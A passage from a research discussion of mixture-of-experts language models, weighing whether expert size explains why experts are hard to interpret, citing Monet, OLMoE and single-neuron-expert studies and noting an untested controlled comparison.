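Standard experts probably do have to cover too much, as Lasy and colleagues' superposed specialization hypothesis assumes. About a third of Monet's experts strongly favoured one MMLU subject and none of OLMoE's did, which fits this view. Some of the difference may be noise, because a rarely used expert can easily seem to favour one subject, but the removal tests show that much of Monet's specialization is real. Existing models also seem to have cleaner neurons when their routing is sparser, although the search method may account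 for part of that trend.

Making experts smaller isn't enough, however. The single-neuron experts were as small as possible, and most were still polysemantic, though that model had only 1,024 of them per layer, which may have been too few. Monet has many more experts, but they share their parts. None of these studies trained otherwise standard models that divide the same neurons into, say, 8, 64 and 512 experts, with the same computation per token, and then scored every expert with a test that penalizes vague labels. Expert size is therefore a plausible reason why experts are hard to read, but nobody knows how much it matters.

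The belief that standard experts are too coarse may also have affected what researchers chose to study. Park and colleagues presented Monet in 2025, about a year before Herbst and colleagues probed and labelled the experts in standard models. So at least one group redesigned experts before anyone had examined the existing ones in much detail.
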